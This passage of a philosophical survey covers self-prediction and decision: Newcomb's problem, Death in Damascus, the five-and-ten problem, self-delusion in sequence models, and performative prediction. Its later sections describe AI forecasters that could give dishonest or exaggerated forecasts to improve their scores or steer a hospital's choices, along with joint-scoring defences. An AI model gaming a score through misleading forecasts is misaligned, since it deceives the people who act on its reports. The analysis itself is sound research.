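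Liu and Price argue that Joyce accepts the core of Levi's view, despite opposing him. In Joyce's model, your credence that you will decide on an option rises as the option comes to look better. Joyce allows you to ignore earlier evidence about what you are likely to do, because your beliefs about what you will do make themselves true, which gives you what Velleman calls epistemic freedom. Liu and Price think that Joyce uses "belief" for what the philosopher Frank Ramsey would have called a forming intention, and that his disagreement with Levi is therefore mainly about words.

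Transparency explains well why predicting from evidence is no substitute for deciding, but it does not show that people who are deciding have no prediction based on evidence. If you have ordered toast on each of the last 30 mornings, you may well expect, while still looking at the menu, to order it again. The difference between Joyce and Ramsey is also more than verbal for the larger question, because cognitivists and their critics disagree about whether a forming intention is a belief.

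### The man who defies predictions

Another argument is meant to show that there are choices nobody could always predict. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, describes a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99% accuracy. If a rebel named Bob sees a prediction that he will do something with a probability of at least 50%, he doesn't do it, and if the probability is lower, he does. The machine predicts Bob well as long as he doesn't see its predictions. Researchers then ask the machine what Bob will do if they show him its answer.

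Whatever the machine answers will be wrong. If it gives a probability of 90% that Bob will raise his hand, he keeps it down, and if it gives 10%, he raises it. An answer of 50% fails too, because Bob will then certainly keep his hand down. Askell traces the problem to three assumptions that cannot all be true:

- Prediction: some method always predicts the outcome of any process correctly.
- Rebellion: some process always does the opposite of what it is told it will do.
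- Co-implementation: the second process can run using the first method's prediction.

The first assumption is the one to give up in this case. A simple device could act as Bob does. For example, a lamp could be wired to go out when a screen predicts that it will be on, and nothing obvious prevents anyone from connecting it to the machine. Askell also finds it implausible that Bob could not defy other people's predictions, and she accepts that no method can always predict him. She compares the case with the halting problem in computer science, where a similar argument shows that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

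The argument does not show that Bob is unpredictable in general. The researchers can work out that he will keep his hand down if the screen shows 90%, write this on a piece of paper and hide it from him. They fail only when they have to tell Bob the prediction. So the argument limits which predictions can be both announced and accurate, and does not show that having an act credence is incoherent. (Some designers of formal agents build in a similar defiance on purpose, known as the chicken rule.)

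Askell also considers the case in which Bob predicts his own choice. He may then be unable to defy the prediction, because once he intends to raise his hand, he may not be able to avoid knowing that he will. But the case still counts against Joyce's claim that it is always fallacious to use how likely one is to do something as a reason for or against doing it. If Bob enjoys surprising himself, his expectation that he will raise his hand gives him a reason to keep it down.

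### Death in Damascus

Act credences have a clearer use when the best option depends on what someone else has predicted. Khan (2023) discusses a well-known example in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. His appointment book already lists where he will be, and he reliably predicts where she will be. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Surviving is worth 10 to her and dying 0, and fleeing lowers either value by 1.

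If she becomes confident that she will flee, she has evidence that Death will be in Aleppo, so staying looks better. If she becomes confident that she will stay, fleeing looks better. The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed a model of deliberation in 1990 that describes this process:

1. Tereza starts with a credence for each option.
2. She uses these credences to estimate where Death will be, and calculates the expected utility of each option.
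3. She raises her credence in the option that looks better, and lowers the other.
4. She repeats steps 2 and 3 until she is certain of one option or has no reason to change her credences.

Suppose Death predicts correctly 99% of the time, whether she stays or flees. If p is her credence that she will flee, the probability that Death will be in Aleppo is q = 0.99p + 0.01(1 − p). Staying is worth 10q, and fleeing is worth 9(1 − q) − q, or 9 − 10q.

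| Credence that she will flee | Probability that Death is in Aleppo | Value of staying | Value of fleeing | Credence in fleeing then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.892 | 8.92 | 0.08 | Falls |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 5.00 | 4.00 | Falls |
| 0.449 | 0.450 | 4.50 | 4.50 | Stays the same |
| 0.20 | 0.206 | 2.06 | 6.94 | Rises |

If she adjusts her credence in small steps, it settles at about 0.449. (Khan gives 0.474, but with these payoffs and this accuracy the two options are equally good at 0.449.)

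This is a strong reply to Spohn's argument that act credences have no use. Tereza uses hers to predict where Death will be, and they change which option looks better. They therefore function partly as predictions, even if someone prefers to call them partly formed intentions. But they do not fully replace a decision, because utilities drive the process and Tereza is still undecided when it ends. In Skyrms's model she can only stay or flee, so a credence of 0.449 leaves her in the same position as the courier whose two roads average 35 minutes. Joyce suggests that she could use a random device, if she has one, that makes her flee with the right probability. Frank Arntzenius instead treats ending deliberation with such credences as itself a kind of decision.

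Simon Huttegger changed the model so that Tereza gradually learns what she believes and wants. Death can predict her action only from her beliefs and desires, so once she knows them, her action tells her nothing more about where he will be. Initially, she thinks he will be in Aleppo with probability 0.99 if she flees and 0.01 if she stays. If these probabilities move towards each other by equal amounts as she learns, they meet at 0.5. Staying is then worth 5 and fleeing 4, so she stays. Khan shows that her choice depends on how the probabilities move, because she would flee if they met below 0.45. The example therefore shows that act credences can matter to deliberation, but not which model of deliberation is correct.

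### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, also involves a predictor. You see a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and you can take both or only the opaque one. The predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected you to take both.

Under causal decision theory, which evaluates options by what they would cause, it is rational to take both boxes, because your choice cannot change what is in them and taking both always gets you $1,000 more. Under evidential decision theory, which treats your choice as evidence of what the boxes contain, it is rational to take only one. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, people who take one box receive $900,000 on average, and those who take both receive $101,000.

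Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that Newcomb's problem could arise without science fiction. The large prize is a thousand times the small one, so the evidential argument favours taking one box whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate. A predictor could reach that accuracy using statistical patterns in people's choices. Neal thinks people should take both boxes in realistic cases. But he argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate your thoughts, and you could not tell whether you were the real person or the simulation. Your choice might then cause the money to be in the box, so you should take only one.

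Levi denies that Newcomb's problem is a proper decision problem. He argues that you need a probability for each of the predictor's possible predictions to compare evidential and causal decision theory, and that these probabilities, together with the predictor's accuracy, imply probabilities for your own options. Rabinowicz replies that evidential decision theory needs only conditional predictions.

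That answer works for the calculation above, which does not use an act credence. The causal argument doesn't need one either, since taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking one, whatever you expect to do. Newcomb's problem therefore gives less support to act credences than Death in Damascus does. But Rabinowicz points out that conditional predictions can sometimes imply an act credence. Suppose you think the predictor is right 99% of the time about people who take one box and about people who take both, and that whatever it has predicted you will do, there is a 99% chance you will do it. Your credence that you will take one box must then be 0.5. You could avoid having an act credence only by giving up some of your beliefs about the predictor.

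### When people think an AI has predicted them

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested a small-stakes version of Newcomb's problem on 1,305 people in four studies. Box A always contained $1. The researchers told some participants that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B contained $3 if it had predicted they would take only Box B and nothing otherwise. They told others that a random device had filled Box B. They didn't tell anyone how accurate the AI was, and it made no real predictions. A third study used imagined situations with the same structure, such as a job interview.

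| Study | Gave up the sure reward when told of an AI prediction | Gave it up in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| First (200 people) | 41.0% | 26.0% (random wheel) |
| Second (601 people), no interaction | 45.0% | 15.3% (random generator) |
| Second, after interacting with the system | 42.0% | 15.3% (random generator) |
| Third (303 people), imagined situations | 26.7% | 10.6% (no prediction) |

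Across the first two studies, telling people about an AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. The effect also appeared in the third study, where 36.6% of participants gave up the sure reward when the predictor was a human expert.

Naito and Shirado think the prediction made people treat their own choice as evidence of what was in the box. This is plausible but does not fully explain the results. By that reasoning, with these prizes, taking only Box B has the higher expected value only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. Participants in the second study put its accuracy at 62 to 63% on average. At 62%, taking only Box B would be worth $1.86 and taking both $2.14. Some people may have thought the AI was more accurate, but those who took one box and those who took both had similar beliefs about its accuracy.

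Naito and Shirado suggest, to explain the difference, that people who took one box tended to act as they already expected to. They support this with a model of people's choices and the participants' comments. If they are right, some people predict their own choice while making it, and the prediction affects what they do. But people could also have taken one box by reasoning only about what each choice would indicate, which doesn't require assigning probabilities to their own choices.

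In the fourth study, 201 people made the same choice five times and learned the result after each round. For some, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. Fewer and fewer of them took only Box B, though 30.6% still did in the last round. The AI's predictions therefore became more accurate without changing, which Naito and Shirado compare to a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation for the decline is that people who kept finding Box B empty had an ordinary reason to take the dollar. It is harder to explain why the 30.6% still took only Box B after seeing it empty four times.

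Researchers could test the crowding-out thesis more directly by asking people, while they are still choosing, how likely they are to take each option. The question might push them towards one option, as the offer of a bet does, so the study would also need a group that chooses without being asked.

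## Programs that reason about the results of their own choices

A program with access to its own code could in principle work out exactly what it will choose, whereas people can only guess. Using this ability to predict what each option would bring removes one source of uncertainty, but it can make the program choose badly even in a very simple case.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, discuss this case, the five-and-ten problem. A program can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and its only goal is to get as much money as possible. It has a complete description of its surroundings and of its own code, and it works as follows:

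1. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "If I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If it finds a proof of such a sentence in which x is greater than y, it takes the 5.
3. Otherwise, it takes the 10.

If the program searches long enough, it always takes the 5, even though each bill is worth its face value and one would therefore expect the program to find no proof in favour of the 5.

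### Why the program takes the smaller bill

Let S be the sentence "If I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0." In formal logic, "if p then q" is true whenever p is false. So if the program takes the 5, both halves of S are true, the first because the program gets 5 and the second because it doesn't take the 10. A proof of S would make the program take the 5, which would make S true.

This does not yet show that a proof of S exists. The missing step is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems that can reason about their own proofs, such as standard systems of arithmetic. If such a system can prove that a sentence P is true if it is provable, then it can prove P. With □P for "P is provable", the theorem is

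□(□P → P) → □P

One might expect a system to be able to prove, of any sentence at all, that it is true if provable. Löb's theorem implies that the system can do this only for sentences it can prove anyway. Applied to the two bills, the argument runs like this:

1. Suppose S is provable. If the program searches for long enough, it finds the proof and takes the 5.
2. S is then true, for the reasons above.
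3. The program has its own code, so its proof system can carry out steps 1 and 2. It can therefore prove that S is true if it is provable.
4. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.
5. The program finds the proof and takes the 5.

Everything the program has proved is true. Its mistake is to use "if I take 10, I get 0" as a conditional prediction, when the sentence is true only because the program will not take the 10. More reasoning does not help, because the program's own choice keeps S true. A program that uses probabilities has a similar problem if it is certain it will not take the 10. It gives that option a probability of 0, so Jeffrey's ratio for the results of taking it is 0/0.

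The order in which a program searches for proofs can affect its choice. Suppose it looks for short proofs first and acts on the first comparison it proves. It will take the 10, because the proof that each bill is worth its face value is short. But a designer could rewrite the description of the program's surroundings to make them harder to analyse without changing how they behave. This would lengthen the correct proof and leave the misleading one about as short, so the program could find the misleading one first.

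People don't seem to have this problem. If you know that you will take the $10 and someone asks what would happen if you took the $5, you might think you would have to be blind. That prediction is absurd but harmless, because the $5 still looks worse. The program's absurd prediction is about the better option, so the program never takes that option and never tests the prediction. Demski and Garrabrant think nobody yet understands how people avoid this problem.

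### Defying, exploring and setting the action from outside

One repair is the chicken rule. Before comparing payoffs, the program looks for a proof that it will not take a given option, and if it finds one, it takes that option at once. The program can easily prove "if I take 10, I get 10". If it could also prove S, it could combine the two to prove that it will not take the 10. The rule would then make it take the 10, so its proof system would have proved something false. If the system proves only truths, it therefore cannot prove S, and the program takes the 10.

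The program has to search slightly further for proofs that it won't take an action than for proofs about payoffs. Suppose it always displays the number of the bill it is about to take, and it can prove that the display will show 5. Taking the 10 would make the display show 10, so the program could derive anything from "I take 10". A thorough search would find a proof that the program won't take the 10, which would trigger the rule, but a search that stopped early would miss it.

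Another drawback is that the rule works by preventing the program from proving what it will do before it does it, so the program can't use that knowledge to plan. The rule is also dangerous if the proof system contains an error, since a faulty proof that a car will not drive off a bridge would make the car drive off it. Beyond prediction, the rule adds a disposition to defy certain predictions, like that of the rebel Bob, but no new information about the program's options. This disposition lets the program analyze the options it doesn't choose.

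A simpler idea is to rely on the uncertainty any real machine has about its own hardware. Demski and Garrabrant answer that a program that is 95% sure it faces the two bills can still make the usual mistake within that 95%. Uncertainty can also mislead a program. A robot that almost always turns left may think it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It then expects turning right to go badly, because it would be malfunctioning, and so keeps turning left.

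Another fix is exploration, in which the program occasionally chooses at random. Suppose it faces the two bills 1,000 times and picks at random in 2% of rounds. It will take the $10 bill in about ten of those random rounds and can learn what that choice pays. Once it has switched to the $10 bill, its random picks will cost it about $50 per 1,000 rounds. The program must not be able to tell when it is about to explore, or it could treat those rounds as a separate case and learn nothing about the ordinary ones. One way to ensure this is to have it take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do, which is a version of the chicken rule for probabilities.

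Exploration lets a program experiment as well as predict. If it only ever took the 5, it would never get data about the 10. But experiments can give the wrong answer when other people respond to what an agent is like. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone applying for a job as a security guard, interviewed by an excellent judge of character. A random theft might benefit the applicant, because the interviewer could not foresee it or might excuse it as a single lapse, but someone disposed to steal would not get the job. Exploring therefore shows what happens when an agent does something unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it does it routinely.

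The remaining repair is to treat the action as set from outside. To evaluate the 10, the program works out what its surroundings would do if a device that always outputs 10 replaced the program. It no longer needs to prove anything about its own code, so the argument from Löb's theorem does not apply. People looking at the problem from outside do this without noticing, because they have already divided the world into an agent and everything else. For a program inside the world, someone has to make that division. If the world also contains a copy of the program, the designer has to say whether the device replaces the copy as well.

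### Two boxes and an expert

Researchers on causation distinguish intervening, which means setting an action from outside, from conditioning, which means treating the action as one more piece of evidence. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) showed how the two differ in a sequence model, a program that learns to predict the next item in a sequence.

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include how the expert knew. The model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds the prize.

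Now the model has to play in the expert's place. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. In its records, opening box 1 always coincided with finding a prize, so it predicts a prize with certainty. It would have made the same prediction if it had picked box 2. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion, because the model treats its own output as evidence about the world.

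With s for the hidden state (here, where the prize is), a for the action and o for the outcome, the two ways of predicting are

P(o | a) = Σ P(o | s, a) × P(s | a)

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(o | s, a) × P(s)

where the sums run over the possible hidden states. Conditioning, in the first line, lets the action change the probability of the hidden state. If the model picks box 1, the probability that the prize is there rises to 1, so the predicted chance of a prize is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. Intervening, in the second line, leaves that probability at one half, so the chance is 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5, which is correct.

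The model could not have learned the second formula from the records alone. Suppose an assistant instead put the prize in whichever box the player opened. The records would look the same, but opening box 1 would now cause the prize to be there, and the model would be right to expect it. Even a model that predicted the expert perfectly could not tell these two situations apart from the records. Intervening therefore adds a claim about what causes what, and that claim has to come from another source.

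### Learning from one's own actions

A delusion of this kind can persist even after the model's choice fails. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best lever with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model imitating this expert pulls lever 3 and wins nothing. The probability that lever 3 is the best should now fall, and treating the pull as an intervention lowers it from 20% to about 8%. Conditioning on the pull raises it to 33%, because the model counts its own pull as if the expert had chosen it, and that evidence outweighs the loss.

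Each model played three runs of 20 rounds. Over the last five rounds of each run, 15 in total, the model that intervened pulled the best lever 14 times. The model that conditioned did so 5 times, because it settled on the best lever in one run and on worse ones in the other two. Three runs are too few to measure the size of the effect, but the calculation explains why it occurs.

The two methods agree if the model can see what the expert saw. If a label on each box showed its contents, the model could learn nothing more about the prize's location from its own choice. Ortega and colleagues therefore expect little harm in many practical settings where observations are rich. For other settings, they propose letting the model act and then asking the expert what he would have done at that point. Training penalizes the model for giving the expert's answer a low probability, regardless of how the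 model acted. The expert must be available during training, since old recordings don't include what he would have done after the model's mistakes.

More recent work supports the diagnosis. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example from driving in which copying an expert fails because hidden factors affect the expert's behaviour. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) finds that conditioning and intervening generally lead to different recommendations when the expert has information that the learner lacks. According to *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), several methods that solve the problem need either a simulator or an expert who can respond during training.

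In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) tried training a model on the results of its own actions. The model had to open a padlock with 15 switches. Ten of the code's settings were always the same, and the other five changed from game to game. The experts it learned from knew the whole code, so the lock always opened after they had set the last switches. The model could only guess those five settings, yet it predicted success as if it had known them.

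Training the model further on its own attempts, including the failures, reduced the gap between its predictions and the truth from 1.3863 to 0.1773, where 0 means no gap. Its accuracy barely changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%. The model had mainly learned that its own actions were worth less than an expert's. It could learn to predict this about itself because it had acted and seen what followed.

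The same researchers describe a second problem, which concerns a model's later actions rather than hidden facts. In a card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win. A player who starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next, and any other sequence loses. A model learns from players who choose at random, and then imitates the winners. Only a third of the winners started with a diamond, because most players who did so chose a heart later and lost. The model therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, even though it would always follow a diamond with two more and win.

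Professor Procrastinate declines his review for a similar reason, because he expects to spoil a good start. His expectation comes from his own poor record, whereas the model's comes from other players. Training the model on its own winning games gradually corrects this. The probability that it starts with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5, and Douglas and colleagues prove that such a process ends in the best strategy. Each step is ordinary prediction, but somebody has to select the winning games for the model to imitate, because the losing games are equally good evidence of how people play.

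### When one's own action really is evidence

Ortega and colleagues treat conditioning on one's own action as a mistake, but evidential decision theory recommends it. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the two formulas above to define evidential decision theory, which weights the hidden states by P(s | a), and causal decision theory, which weights them by P(s).

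Their example is a parasite that makes people feel unwell and also attracts them to cats. Someone offers you a kitten to stroke. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of people have the parasite, and that 90% of them would stroke the kitten, compared with 40% of everyone else. Stroking it is worth 1 and having the parasite is worth −10.

| | Stroke the kitten | Leave it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of parasite, conditioning | 36% | 4% |
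| Expected utility, conditioning | −2.6 | −0.4 |
| Chance of parasite, intervening | 20% | 20% |
| Expected utility, intervening | −1 | −2 |

Evidential theory favors leaving the kitten alone, while causal theory favors stroking it, since stroking it cannot give you the parasite. The causal answer seems better here, though Newcomb's problem has a similar structure and many people find the evidential answer better there.

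An evidential decision theorist can still avoid the delusion about the boxes. The expert's choice is evidence of where the prize is because he knows, but the model chooses at random, so its choice isn't evidence and it goes wrong by applying statistics about the expert to itself. With the parasite, the statistics may apply to you, and evidential and causal decision theory lead to different choices even without that mistake. The boxes therefore show that an agent must distinguish its own actions from those it has observed, but not that causal decision theory is correct.

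The disagreement grows when you have several choices to make. Suppose you can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. Everitt and colleagues extend evidential theory to this case in two ways. If you treat only your next action as evidence, you may go to the doctor, because you have not yet met a kitten. If you treat your whole plan as evidence, your plan not to stroke any kitten you meet makes the parasite seem less likely, so the doctor may no longer seem worth the fee. It is strange to be reassured by your own plan. Causal theory has only one extension, because it treats your future actions as set from outside, and such actions are not evidence about the present.

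### Agents that predict everything, including themselves

Everitt and colleagues require the agent's model to give every action a nonzero probability, because the model cannot condition on an action that has zero probability. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) make a similar assumption for an agent that considers many possible universes, each containing both the agent and its surroundings, and predicts its own next action along with its next observation.

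The version of this agent that plans as well as possible ignores its prediction of its own action when it chooses, even though it belongs to the kind of formal agent most likely to be able to decide by self-prediction alone. It searches for the actions that would bring the most reward, takes one, and then updates its beliefs on what it did and saw. Under suitable assumptions, its self-predictions become accurate because it learns from its choices, but they do not produce those choices.

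A simpler version uses self-prediction to estimate how it will behave after its next step, but it still selects that step by comparing expected rewards. Self-prediction also matters when agents are alike. Two exact copies playing a prisoner's dilemma each do better if both cooperate than if both defect, though each would gain by defecting if the other's choice were fixed. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence of its copy's choice cooperates because it can expect the copy to do the same.

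Predicting actions and observations together can make it harder for an agent to learn what its actions do. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant of AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable environment. AIXI treats its actions as inputs to the environment, while the variant predicts actions and observations as one sequence. In the simplest test, each action is a 0 or a 1 and the environment repeats it. AIXI can learn this, but for some sequences of actions the variant never learns to predict the repetition reliably.

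Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary picks those sequences, so the variant might never choose them itself. Rescaling the variant's probabilities to add up to 1 also removes the problem in environments without randomness. The result is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that such agents would fail in practice. It does show that an agent can predict a whole history well without predicting the results of each action well.

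### Comparing options by copying a model

Comparing options requires applying the same picture of the world to each. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, argue that this gives agency a physical requirement. In their account, an agent must be able to build a model of its world, use the model to evaluate the likely results of different actions, and reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility. To evaluate two actions, the agent needs a copy of the model for each.

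An ordinary computer copies data easily, but quantum mechanics does not allow a device to copy an arbitrary unknown state. The simplest quantum system, a qubit, can be in state 0, in state 1, or in a superposition α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. A device that copies both 0 and 1 acts on each part of a superposition separately, so it produces α|00⟩ + β|11⟩. Two real copies would be

α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩

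The two expressions match only if α or β is zero. Imperfect copying is possible. The best method that works equally well for all states produces two copies with an accuracy of 5/6 each, and the accuracy falls towards 2/3 as the number of copies grows. A random guess would have an average accuracy of 1/2.

Even an unlimited supply of perfect copies would not ensure that a quantum system chooses the better action. Suppose the system can leave a qubit alone or flip it, and its goal is state 0. It tries each action on a spare copy and uses the results to control what it does to a third copy. This works if one trial clearly succeeds and the other clearly fails. But if the qubit starts with a 75% chance of being found in state 0, both trials have mixed results, and the system applies a mixture of the two actions. The qubit then has a 62.5% chance of being found in state 0, lower than the 75% chance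 it would have had if left alone.

The obstacle disappears if the system's environment contains only clearly distinguishable states from a known set, as the everyday world does to a good approximation. The system can then copy these states perfectly and always select the best action. So the argument shows that an agent of this kind needs some features of the ordinary, classical world, not that agents cannot exist in a quantum universe.

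How much this matters for intentional action depends on the definition. The definition sensibly excludes a thermostat, which follows a fixed rule and compares nothing. Adlam and colleagues also exclude a table that lists the best action for every situation, arguing that no table could cover a complicated world. This objection is practical, and they accept that in classical systems using a table differs from using a model only in degree. The program with the two bills is a harder case because it has a perfect description of its surroundings and a rule for comparing payoffs, but fails the third condition because it reliably takes the 5.

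The definition excludes too much if it is meant to cover everything people do on purpose. Someone who leaves a smoky room by the first door she sees acts intentionally without comparing doors, and Larry can go to the barber without considering what else he might do that morning. Adlam and colleagues say they are defining the kind of agency people show when they deliberate, and that other definitions may suit other purposes. Their conditions therefore assume that deliberation involves evaluation and selection, and cannot be used to prove this to someone who thinks predictions are enough. That person could point out that a purely quantum system can still go straight from a situation to an action in a single calculation, since that requires no copying, and ask why such an action could not be intentional.

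## Whether AI systems trained to predict also decide

A program that compares actions by expected utility has a goal because a designer gave it one. A program that only makes forecasts has no such goal, but its forecasts can change what happens if people act on them. Suppose a newspaper publishes a program's estimate of the probability that a bank will fail. If the published estimate is 5%, few readers withdraw their money and the probability of failure is 5%. If it is 90%, so many withdraw that the probability rises to 90%. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy does not determine which one the program should give.

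The scoring rule that people use to train the program might settle it. The logarithmic rule gives a forecaster the logarithm of the probability it assigned to whatever happened, so scores closer to zero are better. The expected scores here are

0.05 × ln 0.05 + 0.95 × ln 0.95 ≈ −0.20 for a forecast of 5%

0.90 × ln 0.90 + 0.10 × ln 0.10 ≈ −0.33 for a forecast of 90%

A program that gave the forecast with the higher expected score would choose 5%, and the bank would probably survive. But the rule only favours the more certain outcome. If the two accurate forecasts were 20% and 95%, their expected scores would be −0.50 and −0.20, so the program would choose 95% and the bank would probably fail.

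Such a program would make a decision by the standards of decision theory, because it would predict what would follow from each forecast, rank the forecasts by score and select one. But the decision would be about which forecast to print, and the program would rank the bank's survival above its failure only when survival was easier to predict.

### Whether training produces such a program

*Predictors as Agents*, an online essay, originally argued that a powerful enough predictor would behave in this way. In its example, Bob suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him and checks what an AI system predicts she will do. If it predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her, and she supports him. The essay concluded that the system would give whichever prediction was easier to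 get right.

The essay's author later withdrew the argument. Suppose the system gives the first prediction 70% of the time and the second 30%. Events then turn out that way in the same proportions, so training the system to match events creates no pressure to change them, even if the second prediction is easier to get right.

This correction seems right for a program that learns only by matching its data. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists other ways the problem could arise. For example, a program might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or developers might keep whichever versions score best after release.

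Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that maximising the score can even favour inaccurate forecasts. In their version of the bank example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once published, and the 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected score, −0.33. But under their formula for how readers react, a forecast of about 97% has the highest expected score, about −0.25, even though it makes the probability of a run only about 94%. The exaggerated forecast scores higher because it makes a run more certain. They prove that every scoring rule that normally rewards honesty has cases like this.

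They also describe training methods that avoid the problem. At each step, the program treats the current probability of a run as fixed and moves its forecast towards that probability, ignoring the forecast's own effect. In their example, a program that started at 50% would end at 10%, and one that started at 70% would end at 90%. Its forecasts would still affect the bank, but it would be wrong to call this a decision, because nothing in the program would compare a future with a run to a future without one.

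### Choosing what to believe

In *FixDT*, Demski describes a decision theory for agents whose beliefs affect the world. The name stands for fixed-point decision theory, a fixed point being a set of probabilities that is accurate once the agent adopts it. The agent follows two rules:

1. It adopts only probabilities that would be accurate if it adopted them.
2. Among those, it adopts the ones with the highest expected utility.

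An agent that wanted the bank to survive would adopt 5%, and one that wanted it to fail would adopt 90%. The theory can treat ordinary actions the same way. Suppose a designer wires a robot's motor to turn on whenever the robot is confident that the motor will be on. The robot would be right whether it believed the motor would be on or off, and it turns the motor on by believing that it will be on.

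This resembles Velleman's account of Tamsin, who goes to bed because she predicts that she will. In FixDT, deciding is adopting a belief about the future, much as cognitivists hold. But the first rule can leave several possible beliefs, and the agent uses its utilities to choose between them. The theory therefore still relies on the agent's values, even though it has no act of choice separate from adopting a belief.

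Demski doubts that such an agent could learn what it controls. Suppose the robot would do better with the motor on, but one of its hypotheses wrongly implies that only the belief "off" can be accurate. If the robot adopts that belief, the motor stays off, as both the true and the false hypothesis predict. The robot therefore never gets evidence against the false hypothesis, just as the program that takes the $5 never tests its absurd prediction about the $10.

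The robot could more easily learn about fixed points that attract nearby probabilities. In Oesterheld and colleagues' example, when the forecast is slightly above 10%, the true probability is closer to 10% than the forecast is, so experience moves the forecast toward 10%. Experience moves a forecast near 60% away from the fixed point there. But a fixed point that attracts forecasts can still be terrible for the agent.

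Demski considers two remedies based on active inference. In the first, the motor shifts the robot's probabilities towards success before acting on them. The motor would then have to work out which outcomes were better, so it might as well use the robot's beliefs to choose the best action, as in ordinary decision theory. The second remedy biases the beliefs themselves. Demski compares this to a news network that cuts its forecasts of bank runs by 10% to discourage runs. Viewers could add the 10% back, and the published numbers would no longer be the network's real estimates. Both remedies rely on something besides the evidence to favour good outcomes.

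### When the forecaster and the chooser are separate

Designers can also have one system forecast the result of each option and leave the choice to someone else. Hudson gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70%. Patients of a certain type die 90% of the time without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast for them can be accurate, because they get the extra care only if the forecast is above 70%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, so these patients get no extra care.

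The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, but it can score only the forecast for the option it chooses. If the forecaster honestly said that 20% of patients would die with extra care and 90% without it, the hospital would provide the care, and the forecaster's expected score would be −0.50. If the forecaster falsely said that 95% would die with extra care, the hospital would withhold it. The hospital would then score only the accurate 90% forecast, giving the forecaster a better expected score of −0.33, and would never test the false one.

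Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved in 2010 that this problem is general. If the chooser always takes the option with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee honest forecasts. The hospital could avoid this problem by sometimes choosing at random, but it would then sometimes deny patients care they need. It could also reward the forecaster for good results, which would require putting a value on every outcome.

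Hudson's remedy is to use two forecasters and give each its own score minus the other's. For each option, the hospital uses the more favourable forecast. Suppose both forecasters predict that 90% of patients will die without extra care.

| Forecast of deaths with extra care | Hospital's choice | First forecaster's expected score | Second forecaster's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 20% | Extra care | 0 | 0 |
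| Both say 95% | No extra care | 0 | 0 |
| First says 95%, second says 20% | Extra care | −1.91 | +1.91 |

If both gave the false forecast, either could gain by switching to the honest one, so the false forecasts would not last. Steering the hospital towards a more predictable option doesn't help either forecaster, because it raises both scores equally. Hudson proves that with this kind of scoring the chooser always gets the best option, and that no other symmetric scoring rule can guarantee this. The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities.

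Hudson tested the idea on small models that forecast the results of eight actions, each with eight possible outcomes. A simulated chooser was more likely to take actions with better forecasts, and the training rewarded models for influencing that choice. Without joint scoring, the models became very accurate about whichever action the chooser took. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the chooser's results stopped improving. With joint scoring, accuracy and results both kept improving. Joint scoring also reduced steering in models that had already learned to steer the chooser. It worked best when the two competing forecasts came from slightly different versions of one model. That setup reduced steering faster than removing the reward for it did.

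These were toy experiments, but they show that a forecaster can gain an incentive to influence how the hospital treats patients, even if it has no goals for their health. Joint scoring removes that incentive and leaves the chooser to evaluate the outcomes.

### Scientist AI

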